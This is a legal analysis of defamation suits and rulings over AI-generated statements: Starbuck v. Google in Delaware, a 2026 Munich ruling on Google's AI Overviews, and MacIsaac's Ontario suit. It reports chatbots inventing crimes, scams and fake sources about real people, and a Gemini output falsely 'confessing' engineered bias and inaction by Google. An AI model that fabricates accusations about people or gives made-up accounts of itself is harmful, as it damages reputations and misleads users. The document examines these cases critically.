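Google's first argument on publication was that Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs or in what circumstances. He had alleged that his children and colleagues saw them, and he described two strangers. One was a woman whose mothers' group was discussing whether to support his business causes when a member pulled up a "biography" generated by Google's AI. She asked him, "is it true you had all those women accuse you?" The other believed, from something he had read on Google AI, that Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot.

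Adams held that this was enough even without names. At the hearing, Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that they would eventually need the names of the two people so that both sides could question them under oath, and called this "probably our problem at that stage".

The strangers' accounts cover only the assault accusations and the riot. To connect the remaining outputs to readers, Judge Adams relied on a Gemini output stating that Gemini had delivered false information about Starbuck to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users". Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this one statement from software that he accused of constant fabrication. Adams answered that rejecting it would mean inferring that the software's statements were never true, and at this stage she could not draw inferences for Google. The system might have tracked its users and counted them correctly. If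 millions of people had received something false about Starbuck, she could infer that some of them had received the outputs in the suit.

Google also argued that Starbuck "himself elicited at least some" of the answers, which would defeat his claim. According to techyes, Google called this "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations". The argument has some basis in law, because a statement that only its subject reads has not been published, and courts have long been unwilling to compensate someone who invites a libel in order to sue over it. Mind Matters (2025) ridicules the argument as blaming the user for asking the wrong question. But it covers only the answers that Starbuck or his helpers asked for, and the member of the mothers' group was presumably not one of his helpers.

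Starbuck attributes some of the outputs of 15 August to queries by an unidentified "third party". That person's identity matters. *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) distinguishes readers whom the outputs might have deceived from people who already knew about the fabrications and were investigating them. A friend who helped Starbuck test Gemma would be in much the same position as Fred Riehl, the only reader in *Walters*, after he had called the foundation.

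*Walters* failed partly because Riehl had not believed what he read. Adams held that Delaware does not require belief, only that a third party "would understand" the statement as defamatory. The decision she cited concerned whether readers grasped that a statement was damaging, which is slightly different from whether they thought it true, since someone can understand an accusation of assault and still find it absurd. The difference probably won't decide this case, because both strangers took the claims seriously enough to raise them with Starbuck, but it could decide one in which no known reader believed the statement.

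Google asked the judge to take judicial notice of its disclaimers, or accept them as fact without evidence, hoping they would settle the matter. She declined because the complaint did not mention any disclaimer and she could not tell what wording a given reader had seen or how prominent it was. Judge Durkin reasoned similarly in *Keene v. Google* two months later.

On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, should apply. Tennessee does not presume that a libel causes harm, but it accepts emotional distress as harm, and Starbuck had described fearing for his family's safety after the murder of Charlie Kirk, another conservative activist. The claim therefore survived under either state's law.

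### Whose knowledge counts

Both sides agreed, for the purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. American law has a rule for deciding whose state of mind counts when the defendant is a company.

The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The newspaper's own files held news reports that contradicted the advertisement Sullivan sued over. The U.S. Supreme Court held that these did not show the *Times* knew of the errors, because knowledge had to be "brought home" to the people in the organisation responsible for publishing the advertisement. Delaware's Supreme Court repeated the rule in 2022. A claimant therefore cannot combine the knowledge of different employees, such as one who knows a story is false and an editor in another department who prints it in good faith.

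Unlike a newspaper story, the answers about Starbuck had no reporter who wrote them and no editor who approved them. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025), an analysis of the Meta suit, describes such text as content that "feels authored, although no human wrote it". Applied strictly, the rule would prevent any public figure from winning a case like this one, however many warnings he had sent, because no employee was responsible for the sentence. OpenAI's argument in *Walters*, that the claimant must identify a particular employee who acted with malice, would have the same result.

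Responsibility could instead lie with the people who decided to release the model. They know that it makes mistakes, but under *Walters* and older newspaper cases, that general knowledge is not recklessness about a particular statement. It is more workable to place responsibility on the people who can stop a reported falsehood from coming up again. Adams leaned towards this reading without adopting it. She described a possible version of events in which Starbuck's letters reached the people responsible for policing the outputs, who then knew that the accusations were false and could have acted but did nothing.

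Google objected that the letters had gone to its legal department and not to its engineers. The judge replied that Google had cited no binding decision that obliged Starbuck to find the right engineer. Since building and managing these tools is a team effort, she was not convinced that the legal department fell outside the responsible group. That is a generous reading of a rule designed to single out individuals, but under a strict reading a company could avoid liability by keeping complaints with its lawyers. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice, so a company that kept complaints from the staff who could act on them might be reckless.

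The rule also helps weigh Starbuck's earlier messages. Sonnenberg knew what was wrong, but nothing suggests that she had any responsibility for Bard's answers, so her knowledge probably counts for little. Krawczyk's knowledge would count for more if he read the post, although the post concerned Bard and not the models that generated the 22 outputs. Adams kept the posts in the case because Google had combined Bard with Gemini and the two might share a design, but she did not call the posts strong evidence.

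### How a complaint becomes evidence

The *Times*'s refusal to retract did not help Sullivan prove actual malice, because the advertisement had already run. A chatbot, however, publishes again each time it answers someone. If a company is told that an answer is false and does nothing, its inaction can become proof of actual malice when the chatbot repeats the falsehood. All 22 outputs came after both letters.

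How much the letters prove depends on what they contain, which the judge did not know because neither side had attached them. Google wanted her to hold this against Starbuck, but she pointed out that Google could have submitted the letters itself. She thought they might have identified the same 22 falsehoods.

They cannot have described answers that did not yet exist, but they may have described earlier versions of the same accusations. That seems fairly likely for the Capitol riot accusation, which appears four times among the 22 outputs, and for the supposed assaults, but much less likely for the parking-lot shooting, which first appears in October. Keene has the same problem with his claims about guns.

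If the letters told Google that its software invents crimes whenever anyone asks about Robby Starbuck, Google would know something far more specific than that language models make mistakes, but less specific than that a particular sentence is false. Adams did not have to decide whether that would be enough. Starbuck's best argument would come from *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a publisher may be reckless if it has obvious reasons to doubt its informant. An editor who knows that a contributor makes up stories about one man, and keeps printing the contributor's stories about him unread, comes close to that description.

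Google can answer that a company may not be able to stop a model as easily as an editor can stop printing a contributor. It made a similar argument in its motion, saying Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. The judge found no authority requiring Starbuck to do so at this stage. The question will be harder to avoid at trial, and the answer may depend on the date of each output. Two days is very little time to investigate a legal letter and change how a model behaves, but by 17 October Google had had more than nine weeks.

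The opinion also relies on the fabricated sources. Courts have treated an invented story as circumstantial evidence of malice, and Adams thought that the articles Gemma and Gemini made up could count in the same way. This applies an inference about people to software without much examination. A reporter who makes up a source knows it, but a language model generates false citations by the same process as true ones, so a false citation alone is not evidence of what anyone at Google knew. The fake articles would be better evidence if the letters had warned Google about them.

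At trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, a heavier burden than the usual one in civil cases. Google argued that his complaint already had to meet that burden, but the judge called this incorrect.

### The chatbot's account of itself

Starbuck presents Gemini's answers to a user on 9 September 2025 as a confession. The user had questioned Gemini about its record on Starbuck, and the reply described "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him, which is broadly accurate if his other allegations are true. Gemini's output then attributed the falsehoods to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagreed politically. It also said that attempts to flag the problem with Google had been "met with inaction", and later that the motive was to silence a critic of Google's censorship policies.

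Adams let him use it. On a motion to dismiss, she would not rule out that the software could review and understand its own design, that it therefore knew of the bias, and that it had reported the bias accurately. If so, Google had gone beyond recklessness and set out to hurt him. "Sensational as that theory may be," she wrote, she would not disregard it before discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions.

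The pleading rules explain most of this. Google said that manipulative prompts had drawn out the confession, and the judge could not accept that without drawing an inference in Google's favour. But the same rules, as she set them out, do not require a court to draw unreasonable inferences for the claimant. Starbuck could properly allege as fact that Gemini had generated those words. That the words were accurate is an inference, and how reasonable it is depends on how such software works. The judge had no evidence about that and treated the uncertainty as a reason to let the allegation through.

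There are good reasons to doubt the inference. A language model answers a question about its own design the way it answers one about a solar company, by predicting likely text. Training does not give it a record of what Google's executives intended, and a chatbot does not ordinarily have access to the logs of other people's conversations. After a run of accusing questions, a confession is a likely continuation, because the training text includes plenty of writing about whistleblowers and corporate cover-ups. A self-report would deserve more attention if it contained something an outsider could check, such as an instruction about Starbuck in the hidden text that a company can place before each conversation.

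Starbuck's own complaint contains some of the best evidence against the confession. In December 2023, when he asked Bard whether it had lied about him, it replied in part that Google had "acknowledged the error and apologized to Starbuck". By his account, Google had done neither. So an earlier Google chatbot had already generated a false report of how the company had treated him. The user count is suspicious too. He appears to take it from the exchange of 9 September, yet he gives the same figure as of the day he sued, six weeks later, when a real count would presumably have changed.

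A different user got an admission of the opposite bias. That Privacy Guy's *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world* quotes Google's AI describing its own answers as "structurally protective of Donald Trump". The blogger immediately concedes that nobody should trust this, because a model pressed hard enough will generate whatever admission seems likely to please. Google's chatbots have thus generated admissions of persecuting a conservative activist and of shielding a Republican president, in each case for a user who already suspected it.

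When Starbuck filed the suit, Volokh called the supposed admissions "red herrings". In his view, a chatbot's statements about facts and law are neither admissions by the company that runs it nor evidence that the statements are true. Calvert's essay for the American Enterprise Institute, *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026), uses the judge's word "sensational" for the theory.

The judge has a fair defence, because Google holds the records that could show whether Gemini was right, and Starbuck cannot see them before discovery. The letters alone would probably have been enough on actual malice. The confession mattered more on publication, because without the user count the suit might have been limited to the accusations that the two strangers had read.

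Still, other courts should be slowest to copy this part of the opinion. Anyone can get a language model to produce such a confession in a few minutes with leading questions, and if it counts as a factual allegation, every libel claimant in Delaware can plead that the company acted on purpose. A federal judge would have more room to ignore it, because federal courts require a claim to be plausible.

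Gemini's confession poses difficulties for both sides. Starbuck needs Gemini to be reliable when it describes Google, even though he says it was wrong about him. Google's best answer is that nobody should believe what its chatbot generates about Google, but a jury may then wonder why the public should have believed its other output.

### What Google only assumed

Google's motion left out Section 230 and assumed that an AI output "can be defamatory". Judge Adams therefore analysed the dispute as the parties had framed it and took no position on whether such a claim is viable in the "murky waters" of the law. On publication, Google mostly disputed who had read the outputs and whether those readers could have believed them. Adams did not need to decide whether Google communicates a model's sentence as its own, and Google can still dispute that. Starbuck accepted that he is a public figure for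 this motion only, so he could still argue later that he is a private figure and need not prove actual malice.

Besides money, Starbuck wants an order barring Google's AI from repeating any statement the court finds defamatory. The Superior Court ordinarily cannot grant such an order, but Delaware's Court of Chancery can. If a trial establishes that the statements are false, Starbuck plans to ask for the case to be transferred there or for the trial judge to sit temporarily as a member of that court.

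The case now moves to discovery, which should reveal the letters, the user logs and the names of the staff who handled Starbuck's complaints, unless the parties settle first. No later ruling, appeal or trial date is known.

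## The Munich ruling of 2026: an AI Overview as Google's own statement

Google can still argue in Delaware that it does not communicate a model's sentence as its own, but it has already lost with a version of that argument in Germany. In Munich Regional Court I (2026), decided on 28 May, three judges held that two AI Overviews about a publishing house were Google's own statements and ordered the company to stop making most of the claims in them. The order is interim and comes from a trial court, but few judges anywhere have explained at such length whose statement a generated summary is.

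### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

The claimants were a Munich publishing house, which sells its books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes on technology and history under the name GeraMond. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", the German for "scam". On 20 January 2026 that search produced an Overview beginning "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It then described subscription traps, debt collectors, paid digital content that never opened and frequent name changes to avoid identification, and advised readers to be extremely careful.

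Six days later the same search produced a differently worded Overview with a new accusation, that people received bills for "Premium Gold Packages" after phone calls they could not remember. Both Overviews cited a law firm's article warning about another company. The article did not mention the publishers, who had nothing to do with that company. The software had apparently attached that company's bad reputation to the publishers, the same kind of mistake that hurt Wolf River Electric in Minnesota.

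On 2 February the publishers' lawyer sent Google a letter, also by email, demanding that it stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address and pointed to an online form, so the lawyer submitted the complaint again. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

Before the judgment, the Overview changed to tell readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious firm that came up in similar contexts. Google presented this as proof that it had done its duty and that no order was necessary. The German law firm TCI, in *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, instead took the change as a sign that Google could suppress a disputed claim once it knew about it.

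### Direct and indirect infringers

The publishers asked for an order that Google stop, not for money. Section 1004 of the German Civil Code allows such an order against anyone responsible for an unlawful interference. Courts apply the section to damaged reputations, including those of companies.

A direct infringer causes the violation by its own conduct. An indirect infringer willingly contributes to somebody else's violation, for example by carrying that person's words. Either can be liable without fault, as the court notes in a clause of the German text (LG München I, 2026) that the English translation leaves out. Unlike a direct infringer, however, an indirect infringer is normally liable only if it neglected a duty to check, and for a search engine that duty begins only when somebody complains.

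A service that carries other people's words can also become a direct infringer by adopting them. The test is whether a reasonable average user, looking at everything together, would think the service had taken responsibility for the content. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), has told judges to be cautious about finding that a service has adopted someone else's content.

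Google relied on two BGH rulings. In the autocomplete case, BGH (2013), a company and its founder sued because Google's search box had paired the founder's name with "Scientology" and "fraud". The BGH agreed that such suggestions could violate a person's rights, but sent the case back to the lower court because Google's liability had limits. According to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, Google did not have to check suggestions in advance, but had to prevent further violations once someone had told it about one.

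The BGH treated Google's fault in the autocomplete case as a failure to prevent harm. The suggestions came from what other users had typed, and a company can be liable for an omission only if it could have prevented the harm and could reasonably have been expected to.

In BGH (2018), a case about ordinary search results, the court reasoned that nobody could find their way through the web without search engines, and that requiring them to check pages in general would threaten their existence. The operator also has no contact with the people who write the pages, so it cannot investigate what they say. The operator therefore has to act only when a specific complaint reveals a violation that is obvious at first glance.

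The obviousness test is hard for a business accused of fraud to meet, because readers can seldom tell from the page alone that such a claim is false. Google argued that the publishers' letter failed the test because the company could not tell whether the publishers had dealings with the other firms, and because the letter had not explained why the remaining claims were untrue.

### Why the judges attributed the text to Google

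Of the two BGH decisions, the autocomplete ruling was the better precedent for Google. News reports have described both as treating Google as an indirect infringer, but WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, an entry in a Stanford database on the liability of online services, describes the 2013 court as classing Google as a creator of content and denying it the statutory hosting privilege. The court still limited Google's liability. So the Munich judges had to find that the Overview was Google's own content and also explain why Google should not get the same limit.

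They answered that an autocomplete suggestion proposes a question, while the Overview "formulates its own answer (not a question)". The distinction seems fair, because someone who sees "fraud" beside a name learns at most that other people have searched for the combination, whereas the Overview told its readers that the shop was known for dubious practices.

The judges treated the wording and structure as evidence that the answer was Google's. The Overview opened by confirming the suspicion in the query, sorted the accusations under headings such as "Typical Scams", and ended with advice. None of the linked pages had this arrangement. But the judges gave most weight to the content. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies or reported that they kept changing their names.

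The judges also held Google responsible for the results because it had introduced the system and only it could influence the algorithms. This control also allowed them to distinguish the 2018 ruling, because Google could check an Overview without contacting anybody, by comparing the text with the pages that the software had used. The judges did not say how often such a comparison would catch an error, though at the scale of Google's search business only more software could do it.

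Finally, people can search the web without Overviews. The BGH had protected search engines because the internet depends on them, but an Overview, in the court's words, is "by no means essential for using the internet". Google said at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search at all, but it offered no evidence. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Giovanni Vetrugno, who teaches private law in Milan, finds this the sharpest part of the court's reasoning, because the privilege ends when the necessity that justified it is gone. The argument may weaken if most people come to rely on the summary and stop opening links, since a later court could then decide that the summary is part of what makes the web usable.

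Some of these reasons support a broader rule than others. If Google is liable because its software produced a claim that no source contained, it is not liable for a summary that sticks to its sources. If Google is liable because its software produced new wording, almost every Overview is Google's statement, even an accurate paraphrase of someone else's false page.

The Munich judges went some way towards the broader rule. Google had submitted customer reviews and forum posts complaining of paid subscriptions that never arrived, unjustified reminders and poor service. Some of the Overview's claims, such as unanswered letters and locked digital content, might have come from such complaints. The judges held that Google had still adopted these claims by restating them as its own, in words the reviewers had not used.

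Google then had to show that the claims were true, because German courts borrow a rule from criminal defamation law that places this burden on whoever makes a seriously damaging factual claim. Reviews by unknown customers were not enough to meet that burden. The court noted that Google had not shown that it or its software had checked the claims at all.

If a chatbot faithfully paraphrases a newspaper's false report about Daniel Marsh, the imaginary dentist in Duluth, the company that runs it has a good claim to immunity under the American *Roommates* test, but on the Munich reasoning it may have to prove that the report was true. The Overview about the publishers was not a faithful paraphrase, because it presented scattered complaints as the way the business operated. A sentence such as "two reviewers complained that nobody answered the phone" would be a harder case, which the judges did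 not have to decide.

### The reader who stops at the summary

Google argued that the links showed users where the information came from, so no sensible person would think Google was vouching for it. It added at the hearing that people know not to trust AI blindly and can check the sources.

The judges answered that checking would not have led the reader to a source for the invented connection, because there was none, and that a speaker does not normally escape liability just because the audience could have discovered the error through research. German press law has long recognised the headline reader, who sees a newspaper's front page and never opens the paper. If the headline makes a complete statement by itself, the publisher is responsible for that statement even if the article inside corrects it. Courts have applied the same rule to teasers on websites and apps. An Overview is also complete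 in itself, and the judges found no warning of mistakes in these Overviews.

They also pointed out that Google was undermining its own product. If everybody knew that Overviews were unreliable and had to open every link, the feature would save no time.

The Munich court imagined the reader as a hurried member of the public, very different from Fred Riehl, the well-informed reader in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The publishers did not have to produce a customer who had believed the Overview. To show that Google's software had displayed the two texts, they submitted emails with the texts attached and a printout of a results page.

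A disclaimer might still change the outcome in another case. TCI reports that Overviews now end with a note in small grey type that AI responses may include mistakes, but it could not tell from the judgment whether the note was there in January. It doubts that a note in that position would be enough and recommends a prominent warning at the top. Walters's objection to OpenAI's disclaimer would apply even to that warning, because the warning would appear on every Overview, true or false.

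### The hosting exemption and the missing defendant

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts information for its users is not liable for unlawful content if it doesn't know about the content, or if it acts quickly once it does. The judges held that Google could not use this exemption because the Overviews were its own content and it was doing more than hosting.

Article 6(4) leaves national courts free to order even a genuine host to end or prevent a violation. The hosting exemption therefore offers limited help against an injunction and matters mainly in disputes over damages. Nobody claimed damages in Munich, so the finding that Google was more than a host may matter more in later cases than in this one.

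The ruling's most persuasive point is that the publishers could not have obtained an order against any website. The law firm whose article appeared as a source had written about a different company, accurately as far as anyone knows, and no website had accused the publishers of working with that company. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a business facing a plausible claim that the AI had invented would have no remedy against anyone.

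This gap exists only for invented statements. If a review site or newspaper made the accusation, the person accused can pursue the author or the site, and the court's argument is much weaker. The gap also results from the rule that the violation must be obvious, not from the requirement to complain first. Google could have no duty until somebody complains and still have to investigate every complaint properly.

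The judges also discussed that arrangement, writing that one could consider requiring Google to check a statement only after someone had pointed out that it could be unlawful. Google would have lost under this rule as well, because the publishers had alerted it by email and through its own form, and it had still not compared the text with its sources. The only limit the judges rejected was restricting the duty to obvious violations, since Google could check an Overview without contacting anyone.

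Commentators disagree about whether this passage preserves notice and takedown for generated text. TCI reads the judgment as abolishing it, and asks how Google is supposed to prevent errors that nobody has reported. PPC Land's report on the written reasons treats the question as open. PPC Land has the better reading of the paragraph itself, although the rest of the judgment classes Google as a direct infringer, and a direct infringer is liable even without a warning. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, suggests that the duty to investigate after a complaint may matter more to search engines than whose statement the Overview is.

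### What the order forbids

The order bars Google from making or spreading certain claims about the publishers in the way the two Overviews did, including that they run scams, lure customers into subscription traps or have links to the other companies. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The court can also order Google's managers detained for up to six months. These are the standard maximum penalties for breaking such an order, and a first fine is usually far lower.

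Google objected that the texts had already disappeared. But German law presumes that someone who has violated a right once will do so again, and the normal way to remove that presumption is to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition. Google had not signed one. Google itself said that the Overviews varied from search to search, and the judges concluded that the old claims could return.

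That makes sense for software that rewrites its answer each time. German courts also generally read a ban as covering statements with the same essential content, so Google could not avoid this one just because a later Overview used different words. But the courts fine a company only if it was at fault for breaking the order, so if an Overview repeated the banned claims, Google could argue that it had taken every reasonable precaution. A court would then have to examine those precautions closely, which the Munich judges did not need to do.

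The order is not confined to Germany, because EU rules on jurisdiction require other member states to recognise it.

The publishers lost on two points and had to pay part of the costs, while Google paid 80 percent of the court fees. The publishers could not stop the claim that they worked with a particular debt-collection agency. Many honest businesses use such agencies, so the judges did not think the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

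The court also refused to ban the statement that the publishers sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious manner. It found that neither Overview contained this statement and that readers were free to draw the conclusion for themselves. The finding is puzzling because the January Overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with a warning about a known scheme that sells subscriptions "auf unseriöse Weise" (in a dubious manner) and collects debts. The judges may have thought that the sentence described the scheme and not the publishers, although it begins with advice to be careful when dealing with Verlagshaus24. They did not explain their reasoning on this point, and the publishers could reasonably raise it if the case continues.

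### An opinion that nobody holds

German law protects opinions much more strongly than factual claims. An opinion needs no justification and may be harsh or unreasonable. The Overview's main accusation was that the shop was known for dubious practices and that many people saw it as a scam. Because the factual and evaluative parts of this accusation could not sensibly be separated, the judges classed it as an opinion, which should have helped Google.

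It did not, because a court weighing an opinion against a company's reputation considers whether the opinion rests on true facts. This one rested mainly on the supposed connection to the other firms. The publishers had rebutted that connection with a sworn statement from the German publishers' and booksellers' association, and Google had offered nothing specific in reply.

The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because software had generated the opinion. The opinion was "not an expression of a conviction held by the persons making the statement". They wrote that offering the search feature was mainly a business activity and at most secondarily a contribution to public debate.

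There is some tension between the court's holding that the Overview was Google's own statement and its decision to give it less protection as an opinion because nobody at Google believed it. A newspaper is responsible for its editorials but also gets full protection for the opinions in them. The judges could reply that the two rules have different reasons. Google is responsible because it built the system and can change it, while opinions get special protection so that people can say what they think, and nobody thought what the Overview said.

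That reply leaves out the reader's interest in hearing about real scams. TCI gives the example of a person who receives a suspicious email and asks Google whether it is a phishing attempt. A company that wanted to be legally safe could program its system to avoid negative statements about anyone, which would make it useless for such questions. The judges weighed Google's interests against the publishers' without giving separate weight to the public's interest in these warnings. They might well have reached the same result if they had, since a warning about the wrong company protects nobody, but an appeals court would probably address that interest.

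### Kiel, Hamburg and Berlin

German judges had held companies liable for automated statements before. In February 2024 the Regional Court of Kiel decided a case about a website that compiles business information from public registers. Its software had assigned a notice to the wrong company and reported that the company was about to be struck off for lack of assets. The operator blamed the automated process, but the court treated the operator as a direct infringer because it had chosen to publish using that software. The case involved a database error rather than composed prose, so it settled only the simpler point that a company cannot avoid responsibility by removing people from the process.

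In September 2025, the German campaigning organisation Campact obtained an interim order from the Regional Court of Hamburg against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Grok had falsely stated on the social network X that Campact received taxpayers' money. xAI had a weaker position than Google because Grok posts its answers from its own account, where they look like any other user's posts and have no list of search results around them.

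Vetrugno sees a convergence in the Hamburg and Munich rulings, a Frankfurt ruling from September 2025, and a May 2026 ruling from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. The pattern is weaker than he suggests. The Frankfurt court accepted only in principle that a false Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, and dismissed the claim because the Overview was not false. The Hamm court applied unfair-competition law, which has its own tests.

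By contrast, the Regional Court Berlin II rejected a perfume company's trademark claim against Google four days after the Munich judgment. Overviews had named the company's branded perfumes and recommended cheaper "scent twins", with links to the sellers. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court held that a reasonably observant user understands the text as a search format based on other people's websites, and knows that Google does not sell perfume. It concluded that Google had therefore not used the trademarks in its own advertising.

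Grünecker prefers this approach. It argues that search engines have always selected and arranged information automatically, and that writing the result out in sentences should not by itself make the operator an author. It also points to an EU code of practice on AI-generated content, which does not treat providers as authors of everything their models produce. The code is weak support because it is non-binding and deals with transparency. The Munich judges had also noted that the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, leaves existing civil claims untouched.

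The two rulings can probably both stand, as SKW Schwarz thinks. Each statement in the perfume Overviews linked to a search result that supported it, and trademark liability depends on whether a company is promoting its own goods, which Google was not. The Munich Overviews contained accusations without a source. But according to the Berlin court, users understand that Google is summarising other people's pages, while the Munich court thinks they take the summary as an answer. A higher court will eventually have to choose between these views, at least for Overviews that paraphrase their sources fairly.

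### The appeal, and what an American court could use

A Google spokesperson told Reuters in June that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way Overviews display web content, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. The company said it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal. It had a month to appeal to the Higher Regional Court, but whether it did is not publicly known, and no appeal ruling had emerged by early December 2026. *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's technology policy tracker, lists the order as in force.

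An appeal could not take this case to the BGH, because interim cases in Germany end at the Higher Regional Court. The BGH could rule only if one side brought a full action, with complete evidence instead of sworn statements, or if a different case reached it. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the BGH in its case, so the BGH's first ruling on generated statements may come in an unfair-competition case.

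Lawyers in *Wolf River Electric* or *Keene*, the American suits over the same product, will be tempted to cite the Munich ruling, which can help them on whose statement an Overview is. The Munich court applied its own test, based on how an average user sees the text, but it found the invented link between two businesses decisive, and an American judge applying Section 230 would also look at what the Overview had invented.

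The ruling cannot help American claimants prove fault, which American law requires for damages. The Munich judges did not have to consider how carefully Google had built or tested its system, because German law does not require fault for an order to stop publishing a statement. Google also had to prove that the damaging statements were true, whereas an American claimant normally has to prove them false. American judges very rarely ban a statement before a trial has established that it is false.

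Damages require fault in Germany too. If the publishers sued for lost sales, they would have to show that Google acted intentionally or negligently and that customers stayed away because of the Overviews. Their best evidence of negligence would be the Overview of 10 February, which appeared eight days after their lawyer's letter. Individuals can also bring data protection claims, but the publishers could not because they are companies.

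## MacIsaac v. Google and the common law in Canada, Australia and England

In England, Australia and every Canadian province except Quebec, a libel claimant generally doesn't have to prove fault, whereas the Munich publishers would have to prove it to win damages, as American claimants do. Ashley MacIsaac, a Cape Breton fiddler, therefore had an easier legal route than Mark Walters or James Keene when he sued Google in Ontario in February 2026. His suit might have produced the first Commonwealth ruling on a sentence written by software, but he dropped it in July.

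### A cancelled concert

MacIsaac was booked to play for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, in December 2025. The concert was called off after community members saw AI Overviews about him and complained. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, the Overview falsely attributed convictions to him for luring a child online, for sexual assault and for an assault that injured someone, and placed him on the national sex offender registry. The First Nation later apologised to him publicly.

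The offences seem to belong to a Newfoundland man with the same surname. By May 2026 a search for that man's crimes returned a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician, according to the National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026). So the error combined two people, like the one that attributed another man's prison sentence to Jeffery Battle.

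MacIsaac claimed at least C$1.5 million, including aggravated and punitive damages. He argued that Google was liable as the "creator and operator" of the Overview, and should be no less liable than if a human spokesperson had made the accusations. He also argued that Google was responsible for "foreseeable republication". A libel defendant may have to pay for harm done by people who repeat the statement if the repetition was predictable, and residents who read that a performer is a sex offender can be expected to tell the organisers.

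MacIsaac also alleged that Google had designed the product defectively and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. This theory requires proof of carelessness, unlike ordinary libel in Ontario, so it was probably a fallback in case a court decided that Google had not published the statements.

Google had filed no defence by May. Its only known response came in December, when a spokesperson, Wendy Manton, said that Overviews are "dynamic and frequently changing" and that Google uses cases of misread web content to improve its systems. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reported that MacIsaac filed a notice of discontinuance on 29 July and that neither side immediately commented. Ontario plaintiffs who discontinue can normally sue again. It is not publicly known whether Google paid him anything.

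### Liability first, excuses afterwards

In Ontario, a claimant must show that the words would lower his reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person, that they referred to him, and that they reached at least one other person. The law then presumes that the words were false and did harm, and the defendant is liable unless it establishes a defence, such as truth or fair comment.

The care a publisher took matters at this later stage, and the publisher has to prove it. Since 2009 Canadian law has had a defence of responsible communication on matters of public interest, which depends on how diligently the defendant tried to verify the accusation. England's public interest defence requires the defendant to have reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest.

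The expert evidence that helped OpenAI win *Walters*, about its general efforts to reduce errors, would not be enough to defend the claim in Ontario. To use the Canadian defence, Google would have had to show that it diligently tried to find out whether MacIsaac had a criminal record. An operator could say that its software checked the sentence against its sources, but in this case that check would have exposed the mistake.

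This makes publication the main point of dispute. Traditionally, anyone who takes part in communicating a statement publishes it, including the printer and the newsvendor. The defence of innocent dissemination, the English counterpart of the American bookshop rule, softened this rule for people at the end of the chain of distribution. In *Emmens v Pottle* (1885) Lord Esher excused newspaper sellers because they "did not compose the libel on the plaintiff" and did not write or print it. A company whose software composed the libel cannot easily rely on that defence.

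### Snippets and notice boards

English courts have come closest to the problem in cases about search results. Users of an American technology forum had called a British distance-learning course a scam, and Google's results for the course showed the thread's title, "Train2Game new SCAM for Scheidegger". The company that sold the course sued the forum's owner and Google. In the High Court's *Metropolitan International Schools Limited v Designtechnica Corporation* (2009), Mr Justice Eady held that Google had not published the snippet. A publisher must have "knowing involvement in the process of publication of the relevant words", but nobody at Google had taken part in the search, and Google had only facilitated the snippet's appearance.

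Eady compared this with a library catalogue. Its compiler is not responsible for what the listed books contain. But if an entry says that a book accuses a living politician of corruption, the compiler may be liable for repeating the accusation. Eady thought Google's position differed because, unlike a compiler, a web crawler never chooses the wording.

Read literally, that last step also protects a company that runs a language model, since no employee chooses a chatbot's words. The rest of the judgment is less helpful to the company. Eady accepted that editors and publishers can be liable for words they have not read, because they have assumed general responsibility for what they issue. A company that trains a system to write answers and displays them above everyone else's pages has arguably assumed the same responsibility. Eady also noted that the school had a claim against the forum and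 had already won a default judgment. MacIsaac had no comparable defendant to sue if the articles about the other man were accurate.

In *3 potential ways generative AI could lead to defamation claims*, Matthew Cleary, a litigator at the law firm Brabners, notes that no court in England and Wales has yet considered a defamation claim over generated output. He expects English courts to have to decide whether chatbots do far more than play the "passive role" that protected Google from liability.

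*Designtechnica* also held that a complaint did not make Google a publisher while it was trying to take the material down. Google could block a specific web address, but it could not "press a button" to stop the words from coming up again, and blocking the words themselves would have removed much innocent material. That reasoning is weaker for Overviews, because Google can withhold them for risky searches.

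The Court of Appeal was stricter about complaints four years later in *Tamiz v Google Inc* (2013), a case about a hosting service. Payam Tamiz, a former Conservative candidate in local elections, objected to anonymous comments on a blog hosted by Google's Blogger, which accused him of drug dealing and stealing from his employers, among other things. Eady had compared Google to the owner of a wall covered in graffiti overnight, who does not become a publisher by failing to whitewash it. The Court of Appeal preferred to compare Google to the provider of a notice board, as SCL's *Tamiz v Google* recounts.

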